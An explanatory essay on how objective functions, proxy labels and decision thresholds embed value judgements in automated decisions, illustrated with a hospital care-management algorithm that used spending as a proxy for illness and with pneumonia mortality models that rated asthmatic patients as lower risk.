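# Specifying the objective function for automated decisions: hidden assumptions and data used without context

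## What an objective function is and where judgements enter it

An automated decision system is a procedure, now usually a computer program, that sorts people or cases and triggers an action without anyone deliberating over each one. Banks use such systems to screen loan applications, welfare offices to calculate payments, and social media companies to fill feeds. Every such system has an objective function, which is the quantity its designers chose in advance for it to maximize, minimize, or rank people by.

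The term "objective function" comes from mathematical optimisation, the branch of applied mathematics concerned with finding the best option among many. An optimisation problem has decision variables, which the decision-maker can change, an objective, and usually constraints, which any acceptable answer must respect. A bus operator might vary its timetable to burn as little fuel as possible, provided a bus reaches every stop twice an hour. A computer can find the answer once the problem is written down, but people have to decide what matters when they write it. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, trace value choices throughout this process, in the objective, the list of options, the constraints, the measurements, and even the approximations that make a hard problem solvable. They also warn against treating "optimal" as a justification.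 Changing "minimise" to "maximise" in the objective would make the worst available option the optimal one.

### From a purpose to an action

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) opens with the example of hiring. An employer's purpose is to hire good sales staff, so it would like to know how well each applicant would do the job. This is the intended target, the outcome the decision-maker cares about, and no database records it. The firm does have sales figures for past employees, so it uses those instead. A recorded quantity that stands in for the intended target is a proxy, and its recorded value for each past case (such as Ms A's first-year sales) is a label. A computer then searches for the combination of facts on old application forms that best reproduces the labels, and the resulting formula is the predictive model. For a new application, the model returns a score,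 here predicted sales. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system takes an action, such as inviting the applicant to interview.

Some systems have no learning step. Officials or doctors write the formula by hand, or use a simple rule, but they still need a purpose, something to measure and a point at which to act.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought to computer scientists the vocabulary that social scientists have long used for the gap between target and proxy. A construct, such as teacher effectiveness or socioeconomic status, can't be observed directly, so people infer it from things they can observe, and the inference rests on assumptions. Even measuring height requires some assumptions. Each reading from a ruler is the true height plus an error, and if the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. But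 on dating websites, men and women both overstate their height a little, men more often and by more, and averaging the reported heights doesn't remove that error. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it should stand for, and Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no test.

### Five places where a judgement enters

People turning a purpose into an action have to judge what the objective should count, over what horizon and with what weights, what it should leave out, and how to interpret the data.

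The choice of objective can decide who benefits before anyone fits a model. Passi and Barocas give the example of an American college with $20,000 of financial aid. The college can cover the full tuition of one needy student, or it can offer $5,000 discounts to attract four richer students who pay the rest, which brings in an extra $240,000 over four years. Either choice could be called optimal, depending on the objective. A college that wants to maximize revenue will offer the discounts, but one that wants to maximize the diversity of its graduates would have no reason to.

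The horizon is the period over which the objective counts outcomes; it ignores anything later. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Someone first arrested in the twenty-fifth month therefore counts as a success. Two years may be a sensible horizon, but choosing it is a judgement, and the training data don't show what happens afterwards.

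Weights express how much one outcome, error or group matters relative to another. They can be hidden in technical defaults. A designer who fits a model by minimising the sum of squared errors makes a miss of 10 units count a hundred times as much as a miss of 1, and according to Laufer and colleagues, people sometimes choose such a measure because it is easy to compute with. Weights between people are more openly political, such as how much an extra dollar is worth to a homeless person compared with a millionaire. Leaving the matter to the market also sets these weights, since a market weights people by the money they have to spend.

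Analysts leave considerations out of an objective by oversight or by design. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth and so moves its orders to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The analyst may not have known about the conditions or may have left them out deliberately, but the formula is the same in both cases. A value can also be included but have little effect, as when a city requires a developer to include some rent-stabilised flats and the developer, who is maximising profit, builds exactly the minimum. Laufer and colleagues contrast two ways of running a city's transport: private firms that maximise profit subject to a required level of access for poor districts, and a public agency that maximises access subject to a budget. Both arrangements account for access and money, but they can produce very different bus services.

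Designers also make judgements about what the data mean. COMPAS's developers treat arrests as a record of crime, but police arrest some innocent people and never catch many guilty ones. Jacobs and Wallach retell a plainer case, which Human Rights Watch reported from Britain. The Universal Credit benefit system added up the wages that reached a claimant within a one-month period. A worker on £1,000 a month might receive one payment on 30 March and the next on 29 April, both inside the same period, and the system would then cut her benefit as if she earned £2,000 a month. The payment records were correct, but it was wrong to assume that the money arriving in a month is a month's pay.

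Ordinary testing doesn't catch such mistakes. Developers hold back some past cases and check how well the model predicts them, but the labels on those cases come from the same source as the training labels, so the accuracy figure only measures how well the model predicts the label. Passi and Barocas point out that if training and test data share a flaw, nobody can tell from them when the model is wrong. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) adds that when several proxies are reasonable, a model's evaluation can depend heavily on which one the evaluator picks.

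Earlier decisions also affect the records, a problem called decision dependency. Software that sends police patrols to streets where officers recorded crime before will collect more records from those streets. Laufer and colleagues cite the commercial program PredPol as an example. Because earlier decisions partly caused the recorded outcomes, the outcomes do not show what would have happened under different decisions.

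More data would not settle these matters. Kasy (2019) argues this in *No Data in the Void* using decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty. Before anyone can use evidence to choose between actions, somebody has to supply an objective function, a set of options, and assumptions about how the data relate to the world. The choice then becomes a fairly straightforward maths problem. For example, studies of past minimum wage increases can help a government predict how the next one will affect employment, provided that they isolate the effect of the increase, that the next one will work like the earlier ones, and that the estimate is precise enough. But the studies can't determine how much unemployment, if any, the government should accept in exchange for higher pay. Kasy thinks economists should consistently side with the worse off, but his formal argument doesn't depend on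 that view, because somebody who preferred to favour the rich would also have to specify weights.

### The threshold as a statement about errors

Weights are easiest to see at the decision threshold, because they reduce to one number there. Suppose a system must either act on a case or leave it alone, and let p be the probability that the case warrants action. Acting on a case that doesn't warrant it costs c1, leaving alone a case that does costs c2, and correct decisions cost nothing. The costs needn't be money; Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

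If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c1. If it does not act, the expected cost is p × c2. Acting is the cheaper course when

(1 − p) × c1 < p × c2.

Adding p × c1 to both sides gives c1 < p × (c1 + c2), and dividing by the sum of the costs gives the rule:

act when p > c1 / (c1 + c2).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) states the threshold in the same form. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, c1 is 1, c2 is 3 and the threshold is 1/4. For a hundred cases, each with a probability of 0.3, acting on all of them produces 70 false alarms and a total loss of 70, while acting on none produces 30 misses and a total loss of 90. The system should therefore act, even though each case is more likely than not to be a false alarm. At a probability of 0.2, the loss is 80 for acting and 60 for not acting, so the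 system should not act. At 0.25, both losses are 75.

If the two errors are equally harmful, the formula gives a threshold of 0.5, however great the harm. In reverse, the formula shows that a threshold t implies a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm, which is nine times as bad at a threshold of 0.1 and a quarter as bad at 0.8. So a team that acts at 0.5 is treating wrongly acting and wrongly not acting as equally harmful, often without having discussed it. Standard learning methods are designed to maximize the number of correct answers, which, Elkan notes, amounts to using 0.5.

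His example of a bank screening card payments shows that a threshold based on costs can be far from 0.5. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank about $20 in annoyance plus the 2% it would have earned on the sale. If it approves a fraud, it loses the whole amount and misses a $20 benefit from catching the thief. Under the rule, the bank should refuse a $20 purchase once the probability of fraud passes about 34%. For a $1,000 purchase the threshold is just under 4%, so the bank will refuse a great many honest customers. Valuing an honest customer's annoyance at $20 is a judgement, made by someone other than the cardholder.

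*To do or not to do* (2021) states that the rule needs calibrated probabilities, not just scores that put cases in the right order. A model is calibrated when predicted and observed rates agree, so that among cases with a score of 0.3, about 30% turn out positive. Even then, p is the probability of the recorded label, so a perfectly calibrated probability of arrest is not a probability of crime. Many offices also never choose a threshold. An inspectorate that can visit 500 restaurants a month takes the 500 highest scores, so its staffing determines the cut-off and the resulting trade-off between false positives and false negatives.

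### How one team arrived at its target

Passi and Barocas give an unusually close account of how people make these choices at work. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce firm, which they call DataVector. A subsidiary, CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of "leads", people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

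At first, nobody could define lead quality. Some staff pointed to a lead's salary, others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was one the dealer could finance. Since dealers lend on different criteria, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. The data scientists needed records of dealers' past decisions to do this, but few dealers shared them.

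Credit scores seemed to be the next best option. The law barred CarCorp from obtaining exact scores without the person's consent, but it had a score range, such as 476 to 525, for about a tenth of its leads. These ranges overlapped because suppliers defined them differently. The business analysts then suggested dividing leads at 500, since market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. The task became predicting whether each remaining lead's score was above or below 500.

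The project had replaced lead quality with financeability, financeability with a dealer's decision, that decision with a credit score, and the score with a yes or no. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. Each step seems reasonable given the one before, which is perhaps why nobody stopped. At best, the model did slightly better than chance, partly because so many people had scores in the range that straddled 500. Two months later, the company abandoned the project.

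If it had worked, the last few steps would have mattered a good deal to the people on the list. Under the matching version, each lead had some chance of reaching a dealer. Under the 500 version, people below the cut-off might never reach one, even where dealers had lent to people like them before. But matching also copies dealers' past habits, including their prejudices, whereas a plain cut-off might put people in front of dealers who had never considered them, so Passi and Barocas don't call matching the fairer design. The staff did not explicitly debate any of this. Business requirements, cost and the available data shaped the target far more than anyone's ethical views did. None of the versions that Passi and Barocas describe took account of the terms on which a borrower would get the loan.

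That example covers one team and one abandoned project, but Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found much the same way of working when they interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare. The data scientists start from the data they have, try a target, reassess, and replace it if it disappoints. They want a target to be valid, but also simple, predictable, portable to other settings and affordable, so they may choose one that a model predicts well over one that is closer to what the client wanted. Guerdan and colleagues are fairly sympathetic to this tinkering. Some of it produced good solutions that no one would have planned, and some teams stopped when no available target was good enough.

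### Wrong from the start, or spoiled by use

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds in its popular form that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People often use it to explain any failure of a target, but it describes measures that start out useful and get worse once they are targeted. Kasy gives the example of teachers' pay. Pupils' gains on standardised tests appear to go along with how well they do later in life, so the gains have some value as a measure of teaching. If pay depends on them, teachers have a reason to drill test technique and neglect curiosity and conversation. Similarly, doctors whose pay depends on their patients' survival might turn away all but the healthiest. Economists call this the multitasking problem, in which rewarding one task out of many leads people to put less effort into the rest.

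People subject to a decision can also make a measure less reliable. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) defines gaming as socially undesirable strategic behaviour that gets people good outcomes they don't merit. An applicant who saves more after learning that a lender looks at savings is not gaming, but one who borrows money from a cousin to raise their balance for the week of the application is. Once enough applicants do the latter, a large balance becomes a weaker predictor of repayment.

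An objective that is wrong from the start can fail without anyone gaming it. A US health-care formula that used predicted spending to find the patients in greatest need misjudged need, though no patient tried to fool it. The same holds for some scores that American school districts have given teachers. Jacobs and Wallach cite a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Nobody's teaching changes that much in a year, and no one reports that he had learned to game the scores, so the measure itself was unreliable.

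The distinction matters because the two faults can be detected at different times. Existing records already contain evidence of a bad proxy, so a designer can check them before launch and choose another. Gaming mostly begins after launch. A designer can guess at it beforehand, but has to keep checking the measure against something people have no reason to manipulate, even if the proxy was excellent at launch.

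### The case for writing the objective down

Decisions made without an explicit objective still involve trade-offs. Suppose engineers tell a school board that strengthening its buildings against earthquakes would cost $5 million and save, on average, one child's life. If the board declines, it has decided that the money does more good elsewhere. It has also set a limit on what it will pay to save that life, even though no one named a figure. A loan officer also applies a threshold when approving loans, but nobody can look it up, and it may well be worse than the one a computer would use.

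A written objective gives critics something to correct. A published set of German loan records came with a table of error costs: 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. Elkan pointed out that both entries for refusal should be the same, because refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is. Correcting the table happens not to change which loans the bank should refuse, which are still those with more than a one-in-six chance of default, but anyone who had used the original to add up a bank's losses would have got the wrong total. People can also change a written weight to see whether the decision changes, and stop arguing about that weight if it doesn't.

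Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, doubt that any single number can represent all of this. People hold different values, and combining those values into one score doesn't reconcile them. They would prefer designers to set prohibitions and react quickly when something goes wrong, as legal systems do, though they accept that a simple objective can be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner. This is a good argument against relying on an objective alone, but a much weaker one against writing it down, since somebody has to choose the prohibitions too. As with the rent-stabilised flats, anyone maximising something else will also do only the minimum that the prohibitions require.

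A written formula shows only some of the judgements behind it. A reader can find the weights and often the time horizon, but it is harder to see what the designers left out, and the formula usually doesn't state what they took a column of data to mean. For example, a reader could not have learned from the arithmetic of a benefit calculation that someone paid monthly could receive two wages in one month.

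Outsiders can inspect only what the system's owner lets them see. Companies and public bodies commonly justify withholding information by citing trade secrecy or the risk that people will game the system. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both concerns can be real, but note that the owner may also want to hide its own choices. They propose that owners first disclose facts that would be of little use to a cheat or a competitor, mainly how often the system errs, in which direction and for which groups. If the pattern looks lopsided, the owner would have to explain it and disclose more. COMPAS is only partly open to inspection. Its documentation gives the two-year arrest definition, which is why so many people have been able to argue with it, but the full mathematics is not readily available.

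## Hospital care programmes: spending used to measure illness

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complex health needs. The programmes provide a dedicated team of nurses and extra primary care appointments, in the hope of catching problems before they become emergencies. The teams are expensive, so hospitals can offer only a few places, and they rely heavily on commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

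Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the largest of these tools. Unusually for outsiders, they had access to its inputs, scores and objective function, and to the patients' medical records. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The tool predicted spending, but hospitals used its predictions to measure illness.

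### How the hospital used the score

The data covered all primary care patients on risk-based contracts at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Under these contracts, a hospital bears part of the financial risk of its patients' care. The main comparison was between 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and no other race. All had insurance, mostly commercial, and their average age was about 51. The hospital scored patients again each year, which gave about 100,000 patient-years.

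The tool took the previous year's insurance claims as input, which gave each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. Its designers deliberately left out race. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who received some background on each patient and considered whether the programme would help.

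### Why the designers predicted cost

A hospital with few places in a care programme wants to give them to the patients who will benefit most. It can't measure that benefit directly, because nobody can observe the same patient's health both with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and forecast need instead. Databases don't record need either, so the designers used each patient's total medical spending in the following year as the label, much as CarCorp used a credit score to represent lead quality.

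There were good reasons to choose cost. Sicker patients generally receive more care, so spending and illness are highly correlated, and one aim of the programmes is to save money. Ziad Obermeyer told Scientific American (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, 2019) that cost also summarises a patient's needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and requires no cleaning. Cost was the standard choice in the field. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted it, and non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies had built similar models.

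### Equal scores, unequal illness

To compare the score with patients' health, Obermeyer and his co-authors counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher, which earlier research associates with a 30% difference in mortality.

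Black and White patients with similar scores had almost the same costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was a well-calibrated forecast of cost for both groups.

Both results can hold because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, it spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients, or $1,144 less after adjusting for which conditions they had. Comparing average spending alone would have suggested the opposite, because Black patients had more illness to treat. They averaged 1.9 active conditions against 1.2 for White patients, and their care cost $8,442 a year against $7,540.

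Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers that are more common among poorer patients, such as distance, transport, child care and time off work. They also point to distrust and to how doctors treat Black patients. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. The hospital's data can't show how much each cause contributed, but they do show that Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

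A simulation then estimated how the disparity affected places on the programme. It replaced White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the disparity but is not a forecast of what a better score would achieve. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which nobody could have known when the hospital calculated the scores.

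### A calibrated score that misranks patients

A score can predict cost correctly and still be wrong about illness, as an invented example shows. Suppose patients in group A see a doctor whenever they need to, and each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year. Patients in group B find it harder to get to a clinic, and each condition leads to $1,500. The model has no data on which group each patient belongs to, but last year's bills followed the same pattern, so it can predict next year's spending exactly from them.

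| Chronic conditions | Predicted and actual spending, group A | Predicted and actual spending, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,000 |

The hospital offers a place to everyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000. Patients in group A qualify with three conditions, while patients in group B need four. Yet an auditor who checks the bills of everyone predicted to cost $6,000 will find that patients in both groups cost exactly $6,000 each. The model is perfectly calibrated and makes no errors in predicting cost.

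A second model could instead predict $1,750 per condition for everyone. It would rank patients correctly by illness, and people with three conditions would get the same score, $5,250, in either group. That prediction is $750 too low for group A and $750 too high for group B. An auditor who checks only how accurately the models predict cost would reject the second model and keep the first.

The industry's usual accuracy checks compared predicted cost with actual cost, so they could not have revealed the fault. A more accurate forecast would have reproduced the gap in care more closely. To find the fault, somebody had to compare the scores with a different kind of record, in this case diagnoses and laboratory results.

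Adding an input to a model can worsen its predictions of the intended target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows when this happens. Suppose that, among people who are alike in every other input, the extra input rises with the label but falls with the target, or the reverse. If the model is linear in that input, leaving it out improves predictions of the target, even though it worsens predictions of the label.

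Their main example concerns policing, but the same reasoning applies to medicine. Suppose two patients had the same bills last year, but one lives next door to the hospital and the other lives two hours away. If distance discourages visits but doesn't make people ill, the distant patient was probably sicker, since her bills were the same despite the journey. A model that includes distance will correctly predict that she'll cost less next year, and so rank her lower even though she probably needs more help. If spending differed from need only by random noise, adding distance to the model would generally help, as most designers assume it will.

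Obermeyer and his co-authors call this kind of fault label choice bias. They define it as the difference between the best prediction for the purpose, which nobody can observe, and the prediction of a model trained on an available label. In a later audit guide, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), they warn that a model that predicts a biased proxy stays biased whatever inputs it uses.

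### Retraining on other labels

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's own data, without using race, that differed only in their label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

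| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others, so a developer could have defended any of them. The racial make-up of the group differed far more than the models' performance did. The Black share nearly doubled between the first model and the last, but still fell well short of the 46.5% in the simulation.

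The middle row shows that the choice was not simply between fairness and saving money. The programmes mainly prevent the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that cared only about money should therefore have looked for the patients with the highest avoidable costs. Total cost was a worse label for finding these patients, and it also selected fewer Black patients.

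The enrolment records suggest that doctors corrected little of the score's bias, though hospitals might argue that the score only advises and doctors make the decision. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been drawn at random from the same score bands. Chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.83), so even the study's conclusion that doctors corrected "a small part" of the bias seems generous. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. The enrolled patients had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, but giving the same number of places to the patients with the worst predicted health overall would have covered 7.6%. Doctors didn't fully control enrolment, however, because it also depended on such things as which practice a patient attended and whether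 their insurance had lapsed.

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the tool's manufacturer, which repeated it on national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same bias. By the company's measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the sample, inputs or training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

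Obermeyer and his co-authors conclude that label biases can be fixed. They argue that developers need better labels rather than new statistical methods, though producing those labels takes knowledge of the field and several attempts. The 84% figure is good evidence that changing the label can make a large difference quickly. It is weaker evidence that the new score found the right patients, because success was measured by counting illnesses and the new label already included a health prediction, so some improvement on that measure was to be expected.

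When the study came out, the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer and hoped to include the changes in a future version. The study didn't name the manufacturer. Scientific American asked eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries about the findings, and all declined to comment.

### What later analyses added

The problem extended beyond one hospital or product. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019) found the same bias in care-management models they trained on spending data from a nationally representative American survey. They reduced it with a different method, simple statistical corrections.

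Privacy rules prevented Obermeyer and his co-authors from publishing the patients' records, so they released synthetic data, which are artificial records with the same statistical patterns as the real ones. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-analysed these data in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, converting the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, very close to the recorded average of 1.36. They then grouped patients who were similar in the facts that predict illness. For patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, about a third of the sample, the converted score was too low by 0.78 conditions. It was too high for the four healthier groups, so the errors cancelled out in the overall average.

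This helps explain the racial gap, which had two sources. The score was too low for patients of both races with hypertension, and about 49% of Black patient-years fell into that group, against 33% of White ones. Even within that group, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. So some of the harm fell on very sick patients of both races, and some fell on Black patients in particular. A hospital that compared only the racial averages would miss this distinction.

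Modenesi and colleagues also trained two simpler models that differed only in their label, one using illness and the other cost. The illness model had no detectable racial gap within any group of similar patients, though a small overall gap of 0.13 conditions remained. The cost model had the further fault of overestimating women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which was not a focus of the original study. The illness model showed no such difference. The commercial score had only a small gap between women and men, so the result is evidence about cost as a label more than about the product. All these figures come from synthetic records, and the hospital never used the score to predict a number of illnesses.

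Another re-analysis, *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), found that cost relates to illness differently among patients enrolled in the programme. It divided patients into high and low on both cost and illness, using the 55th percentile as the cut-off. Among patients with high illness, 38% had low costs overall, but only 13% did in the 452 records of enrolled patients. Among patients with low illness, 37% had high costs overall, compared with 64% in the enrolled records. Closer supervision probably generates more bills for the same illness, though the hospital didn't enrol patients at random, so they may have differed in other ways too. A model retrained on such records therefore learns partly from the programme's own effects, a form of decision dependency. This probably doesn't undermine the original study's main finding, because that study checked whether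 the programme affected Black and White patients differently and found no sign that it did.

Checking the label has since become part of the standard advice. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022), written for models that predict hospital readmission, uses the care-management case to show why developers should check whether their target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a tool that helps developers choose between labels, though it can compare only those that have been recorded. The paper reports that AEquity identified the least biased of the study's three labels from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data.

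Two US federal health agencies convened a panel that produced *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias*. The Department of Health and Human Services has also set requirements on bias in clinical algorithms, but how to meet them is less clear. Michael Cary of Duke University and his co-authors reviewed 109 articles and found no agreement on a single best practice.

### What a count of illnesses leaves out

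The number of chronic conditions is a better label than cost for this purpose, but it also comes from health system records, which include a diagnosis only if the patient saw someone who made it and wrote it down. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.31 a year against 4.94, despite being sicker. If missed visits led to missed diagnoses, the real gap in illness was larger than 26.3%. But Black patients also had more emergency visits and hospital stays, which may have made up for some of the missed diagnoses.

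Laboratory results depend less on how doctors record diagnoses, but they exist only if someone orders the test. In the synthetic data, the converted score overestimated recorded illness most for patients who had no routine laboratory tests but fairly high past costs, predicting 0.92 conditions where the records showed 0.20. These patients may have been healthy, or they may have had conditions that nobody checked for. A model trained on recorded conditions will rank them as healthy either way.

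A plain count of illnesses also sets weights, because an underactive thyroid and heart failure each add one to the total. Few doctors would defend weighting them equally when deciding who needs a nurse's attention, but the count works well enough as a general measure that medical researchers use it widely.

The hardest problem is that sicker patients don't necessarily benefit more from the programme. A patient with six stable conditions and a good doctor may gain little, while one whose only condition is badly controlled diabetes may avoid an amputation. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding those who would benefit is a question of cause and effect, and that health systems assume the neediest benefit most. Their retrained models predict illness instead of cost but keep that assumption. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* warns against treating such decisions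 as prediction alone, because ordinary models go wrong for the patients who responded most to treatment in the past. Testing whether the neediest do benefit most would mean comparing similar patients with and without the programme, ideally by assigning some places at random.

Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, argue that people should judge a health algorithm by what happens to patients rather than by whether it selects each group at the same rate. Their example is lung cancer screening, where a scan is worthwhile for people with a risk above about 2%. In one trial population, 74% of Black and 62% of White participants were above that level. Lowering the Black rate to 62% would require raising the threshold for Black patients to about 2.6%, which would deny scans to people who could expect to benefit. By the same reasoning, a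 larger Black share of places on a care programme is a success only if the places go to people who gain more from them. The study's figures on illness make this likely but don't establish it.

Predicting benefit directly would bring back the label problem. One lung cancer model predicts the years of life a person would gain from screening. Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income and where people live. Coots and colleagues note the concern that such a model may predict those conditions instead of the benefit of the scan.

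## Pneumonia triage: outcomes that treatment had already changed

In the 1990s, American researchers trained models to predict deaths from pneumonia, and the models rated asthmatic patients as lower risk. A hospital that acted on these predictions would have put those patients in danger. The models had this flaw even though their label was sounder than the one behind the care-programme score, which went wrong because medical bills are a poor measure of illness. Hospitals record deaths reliably, and death is what doctors want to prevent.

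### A rule that asthma lowers risk

Doctors must decide whether to admit a patient with pneumonia or send them home with medicine. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting death that might help with this choice. The researchers had records of 14,199 hospital patients, about 11% of whom died. They built the models on 9,847 of these records and tested them on the other 4,352, using only what doctors had found when each patient arrived. Among the roughly 30% of patients with the lowest predicted risk, fewer than 1.5% had died, which looks like a good basis for sending people home.

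*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the project's models, a set of readable rules, included a rule that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to send asthmatic patients home would have denied them the care that had lowered their risk.

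By some measures, the project's most accurate model was a neural network, which consists of many numbers that people can't readily interpret. It had learned from the same records, so it had presumably picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had spotted. They preferred logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient.

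Caruana and his co-authors later returned to the pneumonia records with a method that gives each fact about a patient its own curve, which a doctor can inspect. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did a history of heart disease or chest pain, perhaps because those patients also get help quickly. A doctor can delete the asthma curve or redraw it. Deleting the asthma column before training would be less safe, because the model could attribute some of asthma's effect to a related fact such as wheezing. But to redraw the curve, someone has to decide how much asthma raises the risk, and if nearly every asthmatic patient got intensive care, no one can estimate that from the records.

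### Recorded risk and untreated risk

The asthma rule is an example of decision dependency, and a little notation shows how large the error is. Let X be what the records contain about a patient before the decision. T is 1 if the patient got the intervention, here intensive care, and 0 otherwise. Y is the recorded outcome, 1 for death and 0 for survival. Each patient also has two potential outcomes: Y(1) is what would happen with intensive care, and Y(0) is what would happen without it. The records contain only one of them:

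Y = T × Y(1) + (1 − T) × Y(0).

A model trained in the usual way estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome among patients with the same X. This is their risk of death under the care doctors gave at the time. Someone deciding who needs intensive care wants E[Y(0) | X], the risk of death without it. The two can differ because the recorded outcomes depend on doctors' past treatment decisions, which is called decision dependency.

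Suppose that, among patients with the same X, doctors gave intensive care to a share p, and that it lowered the risk of death by b on average. If the treated and untreated patients were otherwise alike, then

E[Y | X] = E[Y(0) | X] − p × b.

The usual model therefore underestimates the untreated risk most where the intervention was both common and effective. Collecting more records makes the estimate of E[Y | X] more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

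The gap can reverse a ranking, as a hypothetical example shows. A hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without, and the model's only input is whether each patient has asthma.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sent to intensive care | 900 | 100 |
| Deaths in intensive care | 45 (5%) | 6 (6%) |
| Patients kept on the ward | 100 | 900 |
| Deaths on the ward | 20 (20%) | 90 (10%) |
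| All deaths | 65 (6.5%) | 96 (9.6%) |

Patients with asthma have a lower recorded risk of death than other patients, at 6.5% against 9.6%. If neither group received intensive care, patients with asthma would be twice as likely to die, at 20% against 10%. The formula gives the same recorded risks, since 20 − 0.9 × 15 = 6.5 and 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 9.6.

The hospital has 1,000 intensive care places, and 161 patients died under its old practice. If it gives every place to the group with the higher recorded risk, it can expect 260 deaths, 60 among patients without asthma and 200 among those with it. If it allocates places by untreated risk instead, it can expect 150 deaths, 100 among patients without asthma and 50 among those with it.

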